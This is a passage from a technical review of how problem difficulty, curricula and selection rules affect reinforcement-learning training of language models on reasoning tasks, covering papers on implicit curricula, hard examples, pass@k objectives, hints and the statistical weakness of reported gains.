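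The result fits poorly with the rule that favours tasks solved half the time. The model trained only on level 15 stopped improving at an average accuracy of about one half, and it needed practice on easier problems. An average can mislead, though, because it might combine problems the model always solves with others it never solves.

### How far apart the levels can be

If a mixture can replace a schedule, a trainer still has to decide which levels to put in it. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, study how the spacing between levels affects training. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.)

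Their task has d possible states. Each problem gives a starting state and a list of L transitions to apply in order. For example, the states could be arrangements of a small pack of cards and the transitions could be shuffles. The model writes down the state after each transition and earns a reward of 1 if the last state is correct.

The model has an attention layer, which divides a total weight of 1 among the listed transitions, and a second component, which applies whichever transition has enough of the weight. Huang and colleagues fix the second component in advance so that it carries out a single transition almost perfectly. Training only has to teach the attention layer which transition comes next. The layer initially spreads its weight evenly, so the model can do single steps but not chains.

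The outcome depends on a constant C, which reflects how strongly the fixed component responds to the right input. If the chain has no more than C steps, the model learns it from final rewards alone. If it has more than 2C steps, the model starts at chance, with a success rate of about 1/d, and the gradient is exponentially small in L. Nearly all of its few successes are lucky guesses, which carry no information about the right steps. Supervised training, which corrects every step, does not have this problem.

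The researchers also derive how the gradient changes as the model improves. Let Δ be the amount by which the model's probability of writing the right next state exceeds its probability of writing an unrelated one. Apart from lucky guesses, the success rate on the whole chain is about Δ^L, and the gradient is proportional to

Δ^L × (1 − Δ)

In terms of the success rate p on a chain of L steps, the expression is p(1 − p^(1/L)). The first factor is tiny until the model can complete the whole chain, and the second shrinks once the steps are almost perfect. For a single step, the expression is the learnability score, which peaks at a success rate of 50 per cent. The peak moves to about 40 per cent for five steps and approaches 37 per cent for very long chains.

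| Δ | 5 steps | 15 steps | 45 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.00002 | about 10^−14 |
| 0.9 | 0.059 | 0.021 | 0.0009 |
| 0.99 | 0.0095 | 0.0086 | 0.0064 |

When steps are unreliable, only the shortest chains give a usable gradient. But all the chains depend on the same attention layer, so training on short chains also makes the steps of long ones more reliable, and the long chains then begin to give a usable gradient too.

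The table understates the difference between short and long chains, because in a long chain attention has to pick the right transition from a longer list. Suppose training has raised the right transition's score just enough to give it half the weight on a list of 15. The same scores would give it 78 per cent of the weight on a list of five. If it has half the weight on a list of 500, it has 99 per cent on a list of five. So when the model is ready to learn chains of 500 steps, it has almost nothing left to learn from chains of five, and the gradient from them has nearly vanished.

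This is why the spacing between lengths matters. Huang and colleagues analyse an even mixture of lengths. The shortest is one the model can learn directly, and each of the others is R times the one before. The researchers measure the delay between the model reaching 99 per cent success at one length and reaching 1 per cent at the next.

When R is large, training reaches a long plateau after the model masters each length. The longer chains give no useful gradient yet, so the attention layer sharpens only through the faint gradient from shorter chains that the model already solves almost every time. The success rate at the new length stays flat during the plateau, but once the model starts to solve some of these chains, it masters them quickly. The duration of the plateau grows as d^(C − 1).

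When R is a moderate constant, the longer chains become learnable while the shorter ones still give a substantial gradient. Huang and colleagues call this a relay. It shortens the delay by a factor of at least d^(C²/(C + R)), ignoring logarithmic factors. With C = 4 and d = 100 states, the factor is about 200,000 for R = 2 and 100 for R = 12. The theorem holds only in the limit of very many states, so these figures illustrate the trend and are not predictions for real training runs.

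A small simulation with 96 states gave the expected pattern. When trained on a single length, the model learned length 5 easily but plateaued at 15 and 45. When trained on a mixture of 5, 15 and 45, it progressed from each length to the next. When trained on a mixture of only 5 and 35, its success rate at 35 stayed near zero.

### Long multiplication

Huang and colleagues then trained two language models to multiply pairs of N-digit numbers, using GRPO with eight rollouts per problem for 1,000 updates. When the model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on a single value of N, it passed 90 per cent accuracy within 100 updates on three or four digits, but never got a test problem right on five. The model with four billion parameters learned four, five and six digits separately, and could then multiply numbers of up to nine digits to some extent.

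For the smaller model, the researchers compared a mixture of every length from three to nine digits with a mixture of only three, six and nine. With every length included, accuracy rose at one length after another, and the model eventually solved some nine-digit problems. With only three lengths, progress stalled for long periods and accuracy at nine digits stayed at zero. Nine-digit problems made up a seventh of the seven-length mixture and a third of the three-length one, so the model did better at nine digits with less than half as much direct practice.

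The larger model showed the same contrast between a mixture of 4-, 6- and 10-digit problems and one of 4-, 10- and 18-digit problems. That comparison is less informative because the second mixture also contains much harder problems. Neither experiment identifies a critical value of R. Going from three digits to six doubles the number of digits, which would be a moderate gap under the theory, although the work in long multiplication grows roughly with the square of that number.

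### What a trainer would do differently

If these results carry over to other tasks, a trainer can leave the order of problems to the training process and focus on avoiding large gaps in difficulty. A model that fails every five-digit multiplication needs four-digit problems in the same pool, and even a perfectly timed schedule would not supply them if it jumped from three digits to six.

An unscheduled mixture still wastes rollouts. At the start, most go to lengths that the learner cannot yet solve, and later many go to lengths it has mastered. Selecting by success rate could avoid much of this waste, provided that the pool contains the intermediate levels. If the pool has wide gaps, selection might make matters worse. In Huang and colleagues' model, all progress during a plateau comes from problems that the learner solves almost every time, and a filter that dropped everything above a 95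 per cent success rate would remove them.

The theory makes strong simplifying assumptions: training changes a single attention layer, the model already has every basic skill it needs, and harder problems differ from easier ones only in length. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that real hard problems may require rarer skills or appear in quite different contexts, and that the theory leaves out planning and search. Long multiplication fits the theory unusually well because nine-digit problems repeat the operations used in three-digit ones.

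Most of the arguments for p(1 − p) assume that practice on one task does nothing for any other. Huang and colleagues assume nearly the opposite, since everything their model learns from short chains applies to long ones. Competition problems in geometry and number theory probably fall somewhere in between, and the value of ordering them from easy to hard depends on how much practice on the easy ones helps with the hard ones.

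## The case for the hardest solvable tasks

Good training problems cost money to write and check, so a trainer may have to choose a small set before training begins and keep to it. Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) concluded in *Hard Examples Are All You Need* that a trainer should buy the problems the model usually fails.

### The hardest tenth

They gave each model five attempts at each of GSM8K's 7,473 training problems and ten at each of 125 puzzles about seven objects that change places in a series of swaps. From each pool they picked four sets, each a tenth of the pool: the problems with the highest success rates, those with the lowest, those nearest the median, and a random draw. Each training run had 1,000 GRPO updates, each on one problem with eight rollouts. The figures are percentage-point gains in test accuracy.

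| Problems | Model | Easiest | Median | Random | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 34.9 | 39.4 |
| GSM8K | Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 36.2 | 37.3 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 39.4 | 39.4 | 40.3 |
| Swaps | Qwen3-4B | 0.8 | −3.2 | −1.6 | 13.6 |
| Swaps | Qwen3-14B | 3.2 | 10.1 | 12.5 | 22.4 |
| Swaps | Phi-4 | 29.6 | 28.8 | 28.8 | 32.8 |

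Training on the hardest tenth of problems produced the largest gain in all seven comparisons. The paper's abstract reports gains of up to 47 per cent for the hardest problems and 3 to 15 per cent for easy ones. However, the largest gain in the detailed results is 40 points, and training on the easiest tenth produced gains of far more than 15 points in two of the seven comparisons.

The easiest tenth is also a weak baseline, because a trainer who knew nothing about difficulty would draw problems at random. On GSM8K, the hardest tenth beat a random draw by only 1 to 5 points. The margin was wider on the swap puzzles, at 4 to 15 points, but a tenth of the 125 puzzles is only a dozen, and the model practised each about 80 times. Qwen3-14B's gain of 39 points also means that it started at 61 per cent or lower on grade-school problems. That is low enough to suggest that part of the gain had little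 to do with mathematics, and came perhaps from learning to present answers in the form that the checker accepts.

Pikus and colleagues also tested the versions of Qwen3-4B on 15 problems from AIME 2025, a competition for strong secondary-school students. With eight attempts at each problem, the model trained on the hardest tenth solved six, the untrained model five, and the one trained on the median set four. The researchers take this as a sign that training on hard problems carries over to harder ones, but a lead of one problem over the untrained model is very weak evidence.

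### Hard at the start, intermediate later

Their explanation is that hard problems produce both successes and failures for longer. With Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, 34 per cent of the updates on the hardest tenth came from a mixed group, compared with 25 per cent for the median set and 4 per cent for the easiest. Across models and sets, the share of updates from mixed groups accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in the gains.

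This is largely the argument for intermediate difficulty, applied to a whole run instead of the next update. In the one-parameter logistic model, where the success rate p has slope p(1 − p), a task that starts at 10 per cent takes about 7 average updates to reach 20 per cent, then spends about 13 between 20 and 80 per cent. A task that starts at 70 per cent leaves that range after about 3. If the trainer can't replace problems during the run, the first task is the better choice, even though the second would gain more from the next update. But a task at 1 per cent needs about 100 updates to reach 20 per cent, so a short run would end before the model learned much from it.

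The hardest problems in these experiments were probably not that hard. A model that solves a problem 20 per cent of the time will fail all five test attempts about one time in three, so the hardest tenth of GSM8K may well contain many problems of intermediate difficulty. The median set is also a poor proxy for problems the model solves half the time. Eight attempts at such a problem almost always include both successes and failures, but only a quarter of the updates on the median set had this mix, so the model must have mastered most of those problems at the start or soon after.

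The one-parameter model also leaves out transfer between problems, which mattered in the GSM8K runs. A tenth of the pool is 747 problems, so in 1,000 updates the language model practised each one only once or twice. Its success rate on each problem must have risen mostly through practice on others.

A second experiment split the problems at a success rate of 25 per cent. On GSM8K, models trained on the problems below that rate ended at 84 to 92 per cent accuracy, while those trained on an equally large sample from above it ended at 68 to 78 per cent. This is good evidence against training on problems that a model has already mastered. It doesn't show whether problems with a 10 per cent success rate are better for training than those with a 50 per cent rate, because the upper group includes everything from 25 to 100 per cent.

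### The best success rate depends on the goal

A better argument for hard tasks is that the trainer may want something other than a higher pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt. The calculations that favor tasks with a success rate of one half measure improvement by pass@1. But someone who uses a model to search for proofs, and has software to check them, may not mind 63 failures if the 64th attempt succeeds, so pass@64 is the better measure for them.

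A success adds to pass@k only if the other k − 1 attempts fail. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) accordingly writes the gradient of pass@k as a reweighted version of the ordinary one, with more weight on tasks where successes are rare. The weight is k(1 − p)^(k − 1), and in the one-parameter model the ordinary gradient is p(1 − p), so the product is

k · p(1 − p)^k

This is largest at p = 1/(k + 1), which is 50 per cent for one attempt, 20 per cent for four and about 1.5 per cent for 64.

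A trainer could also maximise the average logarithm of the success rate, which counts a rise from 1 to 2 per cent as much as a rise from 50 to 100. The slope is then

(1/p) × p(1 − p) = 1 − p

and it keeps growing as tasks get harder, with no peak in the middle. In the same model, raising a task from 1 to 50 per cent takes about 6 average updates on this goal, compared with 110 on the success rate itself. The stretch from 50 to 95 per cent takes about 20, not much less than the 25 it took before.

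Supervised learning uses the logarithm of a probability as its measure of error. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this measure to reinforcement learning in a method called MaxRL, which differs from GRPO only in dividing each advantage by the group's mean reward instead of the standard deviation. With one success in eight rollouts, MaxRL gives the success an advantage of +7 and each failure −1, while GRPO would give +2.65 and −0.38. With four successes in eight, the two methods give the same advantages.

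In practice, MaxRL's average update is largest at a success rate above zero, because it learns nothing from a group of rollouts without a success. With N rollouts, the average update in the one-parameter model is proportional to (1 − p)(1 − (1 − p)^(N − 1)). It peaks at a success rate of about 17 per cent for 16 rollouts and about 4 per cent for 128. The hardest useful task therefore depends on how many rollouts the trainer can run per task.

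| Success rate | Slope of pass@1 | Slope of pass@4 | Slope of log p | MaxRL, 16 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| 20% | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

A trainer may unintentionally change the goal by choosing a different method. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) works out which function of the success rate, p, each common method maximises. The most basic policy gradient maximises p itself. GRPO comes close to maximising arcsin √p, which gives more weight to both very hard and very easy tasks, although the slope of this function in the one-parameter model still peaks at a success rate of 50 per cent.

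### What happened when researchers changed the goal

Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, train directly for pass@k by adjusting the rewards within each group of 16 rollouts. After ordinary training, a nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model solved 22.2 per cent of MATH problems in a single attempt (pass@1) and 42.6 per cent within 16 attempts (pass@16). When it was trained for pass@8 instead, pass@1 was slightly lower, at 20.7 per cent, and pass@16 was higher, at 48.4 per cent. Another run trained for pass@8 for the first 1,500 steps and for pass@1 after that, which kept gains over several attempts without reducing pass@1.

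On harder tasks, training for pass@8 improved even the single-attempt score, pass@1. The tasks were the easier public puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, in which the solver must infer a hidden rule from coloured grids. During ordinary training, the same model solved only 12 per cent of the training puzzles at least once, and its final pass@1 on test puzzles was 2 per cent. Training for pass@8 raised these figures to 84 and 27 per cent. Apparently, a model that starts near zero has to find more correct solutions before it can solve any puzzles reliably.

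MaxRL did well for a similar reason. On a million computer-generated mazes, it did better with 16 rollouts per maze than GRPO did with 128. Two Qwen3 models trained with MaxRL on about 50,000 mathematics problems matched or beat their GRPO counterparts on all four main tests.

MaxRL does less well on GSM8K if the aim is fast improvement. The researchers trained a small model for 50 passes through the same problems. GRPO reached its best pass@1 after about 10 passes. MaxRL overtook it only at about 30, then reached a higher peak. If training had been limited to 10 passes, GRPO would have been the better choice. *ANCORA* (2026), which uses the same divisor as MaxRL, reports no large or consistent difference between that divisor and GRPO's in early runs, though these were not a controlled comparison.

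### Problems the model never solves

All these goals give more weight to successes that have already happened. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for pass@k on problems it had failed 128 times out of 128. The model solved no more of them than with ordinary training, and larger values of k made the results worse. This is consistent with the ARC result, because the model there had a few successes to build on.

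The obvious remedy is more rollouts. In *DARE*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that selecting problems by difficulty alone leaves many hard ones unsolved, so they give hard problems a larger share of the rollouts. But a problem with success rate p needs about 1/p attempts for one success, or 1,000 attempts at a rate of 0.1 per cent.

Hints are easier to produce if someone has already written a solution. Qu and colleagues show the model the opening of a correct solution and ask it to continue. They look for the shortest opening that lets the model succeed at least once, then train on an equal mix of problems with and without hints. They update the model only on its own continuations, so it never learns to copy the hint. The figures below are for tests without hints, and the hard problems in those tests are the ones the model trained on.

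| Training problems | Hard, pass@1 | Hard, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% |
| Hard | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% |
| Hard, with hints added | 15.5% | 42.5% | 53.1% |
| Hard and easier | 8.2% | 23.8% | 57.2% |
| Hard and easier, with hints added | 14.3% | 38.9% | 58.8% |

The model could still solve some of the problems it had failed 128 times. The untrained model solved 7 per cent of this group with 16 fresh attempts at each problem, and plain reinforcement learning on the group raised pass@1 from 0.6 to 13.6 per cent. Adding hints raised pass@1 by only 2 more points, but raised pass@16 by 10.

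Hints helped most when the model trained on hard problems alongside easier ones. With 1,000 easier problems in the mixture, pass@1 on the hard problems was 2.2 per cent without hints and 14.0 per cent with them. Qu and colleagues attribute this to interference, in which updates that improve performance on the easier problems impede progress on the harder ones. This seems to be the opposite of what Ran-Milo and colleagues found with their chains of equations, where easy problems made hard ones learnable. The results may differ because of how much the easy and hard problems have in common. In a small test with one hard and one easy problem, an unrelated easy problem impeded learning on the hard one much more than a closely related one did.

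The AIME scores are evidence against training on hard problems alone. The starting model solved the easier problems in the table about 30 per cent of the time, which puts them at the edge of competence. Adding them raised the AIME score by about 8 points, while adding hints raised it by about 4. The mixture contained twice as many distinct problems, so difficulty may not fully explain the gain. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) also reports that a model trained only on hard problems kept solving more of those it had never solved before, but gradually forgot easy ones.

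In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) present PrefixRL, a method that doesn't need written solutions. It samples the starting model until the model solves a problem once, then uses the first 40 to 80 per cent of that solution as the hint. They applied it to 1,000 problems that an eight-billion-parameter Llama model had failed to solve in 512 attempts. If such problems have a success rate of one in 1,000, finding one solution to each takes about a million attempts in total. Even including this sampling, PrefixRL reached the same training accuracy with half the computation of the best alternative, which fine-tuned the model on the full solutions before reinforcement learning. The model's pass@1 on AIME 2025 rose from 38.2 to 61.3 per cent. PrefixRL needs even less computation if the solutions are already available from earlier runs.

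Setlur and colleagues found that practice with hints helped a model solve problems without them, even when it trained only on the versions with hints. Qu and colleagues suggest this happens because a model often goes back over the steps in the hint while it works, and so practises reaching the point where the hint ends. When they told the model not to repeat anything from the hint, it did better on problems with hints and worse on those without.

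A hint turns a very hard task into an intermediate one. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) adjusts the length of the hint to aim for a success rate of one half. Methods like this therefore extend the intermediate-difficulty rule to very hard tasks more than they offer an alternative to it.

*MagicBeanStalk* (2026) uses problems that a model fails to solve to identify the abilities it lacks. The researchers collected solutions to 98 of these problems from stronger models and identified the steps each solution required. They then gave the weaker model a simpler subproblem that called for one of the missing abilities. Given this subproblem, the model solved 78 of the 98 original problems at least once, and its average accuracy rose from zero to 47 per cent. The method requires a stronger model that can already solve the problem, which the developer of the strongest model does not have.

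A trainer might also try to use the failures directly. The formula behind MaxRL implies an update even when every attempt in a group fails, which would make each of those attempts a little less likely. The researchers left this update out because training went better without it. A hard problem has far more wrong answers than right ones, so making eight wrong answers less likely probably moves the model mostly towards other wrong answers.

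### Rare successes and lucky ones

Telling the hardest solvable tasks apart from impossible ones takes many attempts. If a task has a success rate of 1 per cent, 64 attempts will all fail about half the time. But a success on such a task has a large effect. *Max Out GRPO Signal* points out that GRPO's advantage for a correct rollout grows as √((1 − p)/p), where p is the success rate. This is 1 at a success rate of 50 per cent and about 10 at 1 per cent.

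That is a problem because not every right answer comes from sound reasoning. Suppose that flawed reasoning reaches the right answer once in 100 attempts. Then about 1 per cent of a model's successes are lucky on a problem where it reasons correctly half the time, but about half are lucky on a problem where it reasons correctly 1 per cent of the time. The problem is much worse with multiple-choice questions, because blind guesses often succeed. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) recommends adding more wrong options for this reason.

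Some evidence suggests that lucky successes do harm. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained a model on one problem at a time. Hard problems that never produced a success changed the model little. Those with an occasional success had unpredictable effects, and many of these problems damaged the model's reasoning. The rewarded solutions to the harmful problems often reached the right final answer without a valid argument.

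*The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) provides similar evidence, using GPT-5-mini to grade the reasoning in solutions with correct final answers. The grades were lower for problems that had been hard at the start, and they stayed low throughout training on the problems that the model being trained failed to learn. Checking each step, as proof-checking software does, would remove most of this objection, but most of the experiments here check only the final answer.

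Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization*, training only on problems with a predicted success rate between 20 and 80 per cent, a range they call a heuristic for use with noisy estimates. This range excludes problems with a success rate of about 11 per cent, which contribute most to pass@8 in the one-parameter model, so it is better suited to a trainer who cares about the first attempt than to one who can use eight.

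## The case that choosing by difficulty adds little

Drawing problems at random from a large, varied pool already gives much of the benefit of choosing them by difficulty. GRPO learns only from mixed groups, in which some attempts at a problem succeed and others fail, so it learns from problems at the edge of the model's competence. As the model improves, other problems in the pool start to produce mixed groups without anyone having to select them.

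A rule can still replace random problems that would not produce mixed groups, but its benefit depends on how common those problems are in the pool. A perfect rule would raise the number of useful groups per update by a quarter if 80 of every 100 random problems already produce mixed groups, and fivefold if only 20 do. The sceptical view is that a sensible pool is usually closer to the first case, and that larger reported gains come from small pools, weak baselines or chance. Some of the results above fit this view. Uniform sampling won on MATH500 in Gu and colleagues' experiments, and the hardest tenth of GSM8K did only slightly better than a random draw.

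### Hundreds of schedules for the same images

*When Do Curricula Work?* (Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur, 2020) is the largest test of ordering training examples by difficulty, and it predates most of the work on language models. Wu and colleagues trained over 25,000 networks to classify images, mostly from CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, two standard collections of small images. They rated an image as easy if networks that had not trained on it usually classified it correctly.

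Wu and colleagues tried 180 schedules, each of which started with a fraction of the images and added the rest over time. The schedules differed in how many images they started with and how quickly they added more. Wu and colleagues ran each schedule three times with the easiest images first, three times with the hardest first and three times in random order.

Many of these schedules beat the average of 540 ordinary training runs, but many schedules with no effect would also beat it by chance. If the accuracy of single runs has a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, the highest of 180 three-run averages will be about half a point above the true mean. Wu and colleagues therefore split the ordinary runs into 180 groups of three and used the best group's average as a second baseline. No schedule did significantly better than this second baseline, and easy-first, hard-first and random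 order did about equally well.

Choosing by difficulty may add little because networks tend to learn examples in a similar order anyway. Convolutional networks (the usual kind for images) learned the CIFAR10 images in much the same order across many designs and training methods. An easy-first schedule barely changed that order, while a hard-first schedule did change it.

The researchers found two exceptions, one of which was short training. When they cut training from 100 passes through the data to about five or one, easy-first schedules beat ordinary training, and the advantage was larger with one pass. Hard-first schedules did not help. With a single pass, gradually adding images in random order also helped, so part of the benefit came from starting with fewer images.

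The other exception was wrong labels. Easy-first schedules performed best by a wide margin after the researchers scrambled 20 to 80 per cent of the CIFAR100 labels. But at 20 and 60 per cent noise, the best schedules in effect left out the mislabelled images throughout training, so the benefit came from excluding those images and hardly from the order of the rest. Both exceptions also held on larger collections of food photographs.

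### Easy-to-hard schedules for reasoning

The order of tasks could matter more in reinforcement learning, where tasks that give no training signal can slow learning. Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, using computer-generated problems whose difficulty they could set exactly. The first type involves a chain of quantities. For example, Joshua has 15 metres of rope, gets 14 more, and then has 5 more than Alex, so how much does Alex have? The second type asks for the sum of a list of possessions, and the third is a logic puzzle about people who each always lie or always tell the truth.

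They compared random sampling with four schedules. One moved up through the difficulty levels one at a time, one moved down the same way, and two gradually widened the range of levels. Every run had the same number of updates. The table gives accuracy after GRPO for some of their six models. Training covered chains of up to five steps and sums of up to ten items, so the longer problems test whether the skill extends to harder cases.

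| Model and problem | Before training | Random order | Easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, 5-step chains | 39% | 90% | 91% |
| Llama 1B, 10-step chains | 5% | 60% | 63% |
| Qwen 0.6B, 5-step chains | 66% | 80% | 85% |
| Qwen 0.6B, 10-step chains | 33% | 53% | 56% |
| Llama 3B, 10-item sums | 26% | 95% | 97% |
| Llama 3B, 14-item sums | 16% | 95% | 89% |

Training changed scores a lot, but the order of the problems had almost no effect. With 128 test problems per level, a gap of 6 points between two mid-range scores is about one standard error, so a gap that size in a single row is weak evidence. The easy-to-hard schedule did at least as well as random order at every level for the small Qwen model on chains, but it did worse at most levels for the larger Llama model on sums. Mordig and colleagues also found no consistently best schedule among the others they tested, or when they trained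 with PPO or supervised fine-tuning.

These problems left little for a schedule to improve, because the model could learn from every level at once. Before training, the one-billion-parameter Llama model already solved 95 per cent of one-step chains and 39 per cent of five-step ones. Adjacent levels also differed by only one step. The theorems that favour easy-to-hard order apply to learners that get almost no signal from the hard tasks, and Ran-Milo and colleagues found that an unscheduled mixture can be enough even then. Mordig and colleagues compared accuracy after a fixed number of updates, so a schedule could have sped up the early stages without affecting their main results. They acknowledge this, and say that their results do not rule out schedules that adapt to the model.

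### How one level of difficulty affects another

Ding and Ye (2026) argue in *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics* that the value of a schedule depends on the task. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on supplied solutions to Sudoku puzzles, school-style mathematics problems (iGSM) and programming exercises. The mixed schedule in the table runs from easy to hard, with random examples replacing half of each stage.

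| Task | Easy to hard | Mixed | Random | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 20.5% | 19.0% | 16.4% | 23.1% |
| iGSM | 35.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% | 42.8% |
| Code | 58.0% | 58.2% | 60.7% | 61.9% |

A different fixed schedule scores highest on each task. However, the iGSM and code tests have only 200 problems each, so the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 5 points. Sudoku, with 1,000 test puzzles, is the only task where the gap between easy-to-hard and random order is larger than test noise would readily explain.

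Their explanation starts from the gradient, the list of the error's slopes, one for each parameter. If g(easy) and g(hard) are the gradients of the error on easy and hard problems, an update on the hard ones lowers the error on the easy ones by approximately

step size × g(easy) · g(hard)

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Dividing this by the reduction from an update on the easy problems themselves gives what Ding and Ye call relative transfer:

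g(easy) · g(hard) ÷ g(easy) · g(easy)

Suppose a model has two parameters and g(easy) is (2, 0). If g(hard) is (1, 1), the relative transfer is 2/4, so practice on hard problems helps with easy ones half as much as direct practice would. If g(hard) is (−1, 1), it is −0.5, so practice on hard problems makes the model worse at easy ones.

Ding and Ye measured transfer to the easier levels at the last stage of the easy-to-hard schedule, when the model trains only on the hardest level. Transfer was strong on Sudoku and much weaker on mathematics and code. They conclude that a model can finish training on only hard Sudokus without losing its earlier skills, but needs to keep practicing easier problems in mathematics and code.

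This plausibly explains how an easy-to-hard schedule can do harm at the end. But it does not explain why starting with easy Sudokus would beat a random order, since hard puzzles that teach every level should be useful from the beginning. Three tasks are also too few to test an explanation that the researchers developed from those same tasks.

The adaptive method in the last column re-estimates relative transfer every 25 steps and trains more on the levels that benefit least from the current one. It came first on all three tasks, and it beat the best fixed schedule on Sudoku and iGSM with three larger models. The largest gain was 20 points, for a Llama model on iGSM. But unlike random sampling, the method has thresholds that need tuning. Changing one threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 lowered its code score to 60.3 per cent, slightly below random order.

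### When every order seems to help

Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) judged ordering more favourably in *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*. They fine-tuned three models on 20,000 mathematics problems with solutions, sorted by ten measures of difficulty. Some measures described the problem, such as the number of reasoning steps, and others described the model, such as its success rate, its confidence or the probability it assigned to the text. They trained on each ordering both from easy to hard and from hard to easy, and tested the models on five sets of 512 problems.

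They conclude that order matters but that no single order is always best. When they sorted by reasoning steps, for example, the Llama model scored 70.9 per cent on GSM8K with the hardest problems first, 60.4 with the easiest first and 62.5 in shuffled order. On the harder MATH problems, easiest first did best. When they sorted by how surprising the text was, easiest first did better in all ten comparisons for Llama and Gemma, but in only one of five for Mistral.

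The evidence that order matters at all is weaker than it looks, because each model has only one shuffled run as a baseline. For Mistral, 18 of the 20 orderings beat that baseline on ASDiv, a set of simple word problems, and none beat it on MATH. An ordering and its reverse usually either both beat the baseline or both failed to. A shuffled run that happened to do badly on ASDiv and well on MATH would produce this pattern.

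One of the ten measures was the learnability score, p(1 − p), which is highest for problems solved about half the time. Starting with the highest-scoring problems beat starting with the lowest-scoring in 12 of 15 comparisons, and beat shuffled order in 13. This is the best support in these experiments for giving priority to problems solved about half the time. But five of the 12 wins are doubtful, because Mistral's scores for the lowest-first order are identical to its scores in another table for an ordering by success rate.

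Jia and colleagues also ran a coarser version that split the problems into three groups by p(1 − p), shuffled them within each group and trained on the highest group first. This schedule is nearly the same, yet Gemma's score on one test, MathBench, fell from 36.7 to 25.8 per cent. If such a small change can move a score by 11 points, a gap of 3 or 4 points between two single runs is weak evidence about which order is better.

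### Ordering tests and selection tests

Most of the experiments above test the order of the examples, not which examples are used, and they fix the difficulty ratings before training begins. They count against arranging a dataset from easy to hard, but they have little bearing on a rule that keeps measuring the model's success rate and discards problems that give no training signal, because in an ordering test those problems stay in the data.

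Jia and colleagues included one selection test. They sorted the problems by each of several measures, trained Llama on one third at a time, and compared each third with a random subset of the same size. For most measures, including success rate (p), training on the middle third tended to work best. It also worked best when they sorted by p(1 − p), even though that sorting puts the problems nearest a 50 per cent success rate in the top third.

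Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DataFlex-RL*, ran a much more careful comparison, using reinforcement learning. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on 15,000 mathematics, logic and science problems, and ran each of 13 configurations 12 times, with a different random seed each time. Ordinary GRPO with uniform sampling raised average accuracy on 12 tests from 42.0 to 49.8 per cent. The table gives the further change in average accuracy from some of the methods they added.

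| Method | Change in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only groups with 2 or 3 successes in 5 | +0.08 | −0.67 to 0.82 |
| Keep the half of the rollouts with the largest advantages | −0.38 | −1.14 to 0.38 |
| Keep the most varied half of each group | −0.58 | −1.39 to 0.23 |
| Favour the subject where scores change fastest | +0.16 | −0.61 to 0.93 |

The last row uses a fixed equal mixture of subjects as its baseline. None of the eight selection and reweighting methods clearly beat uniform sampling, and none of the three adaptive mixtures clearly beat the fixed one. Judging by its interval, the filter in the first row is unlikely to add more than about 0.8 points, roughly a tenth of the gain from GRPO itself.

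But this filter drops groups without replacing them. Ordinary GRPO already ignores groups with zero or five successes, so the filter differs from the baseline mainly by discarding groups with one or four, which do provide a training signal. DAPO's filter instead samples more problems until the batch is full of groups with both successes and failures. Liang and colleagues did not test that, and they do not claim that their methods are equivalent to uniform sampling. The learning-progress method chose only among three broad subjects, so it could not shift practice within a subject from problems the model had mastered to those on which it was improving.

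### How chance picks a winner

Keeping the half of the rollouts with the largest advantages was the best selection method after the first three seeds, but it was below the baseline after 12. The margin of error for the filter on mixed groups is about 0.75 points either way with 12 seeds. If there were three seeds and the same variation between runs, it would be about 2.9 points, which is more than most of the differences researchers report between methods.

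The choice of tests can also change which method ranks best. Liang and colleagues ranked nine configurations of a related model on six tests, five of them in mathematics, and again on all 12, which include logic. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.33, so configurations that ranked high on one tended to rank lower on the other.

These studies show how publication bias could arise, though none of them measures it. A team that tries several selection rules with three seeds each, and writes up the best, will often have an apparent improvement to report even if no rule helps. Liang and colleagues add that new selection methods are often introduced alongside changes to the model, the prompts or the number of rollouts, which makes it hard to attribute any improvement to the selection.

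### Small pools and short runs

The claim that reported gains come from small pools is partly right. Suppose 40 per cent of a pool is useful to the model. In random draws of ten problems, the useful share has a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, so two draws can differ greatly. In draws of 1,000, it is about 1.5 points. Consistent with this, *Single-Rollout Hidden-State Dynamics for Training-Free RLVR Data Selection* (Wu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning from very few problems as highly sensitive to which ones a trainer picks. But a larger random draw only makes the useful share more predictable, and about 60 per cent of its problems still teach the model nothing.

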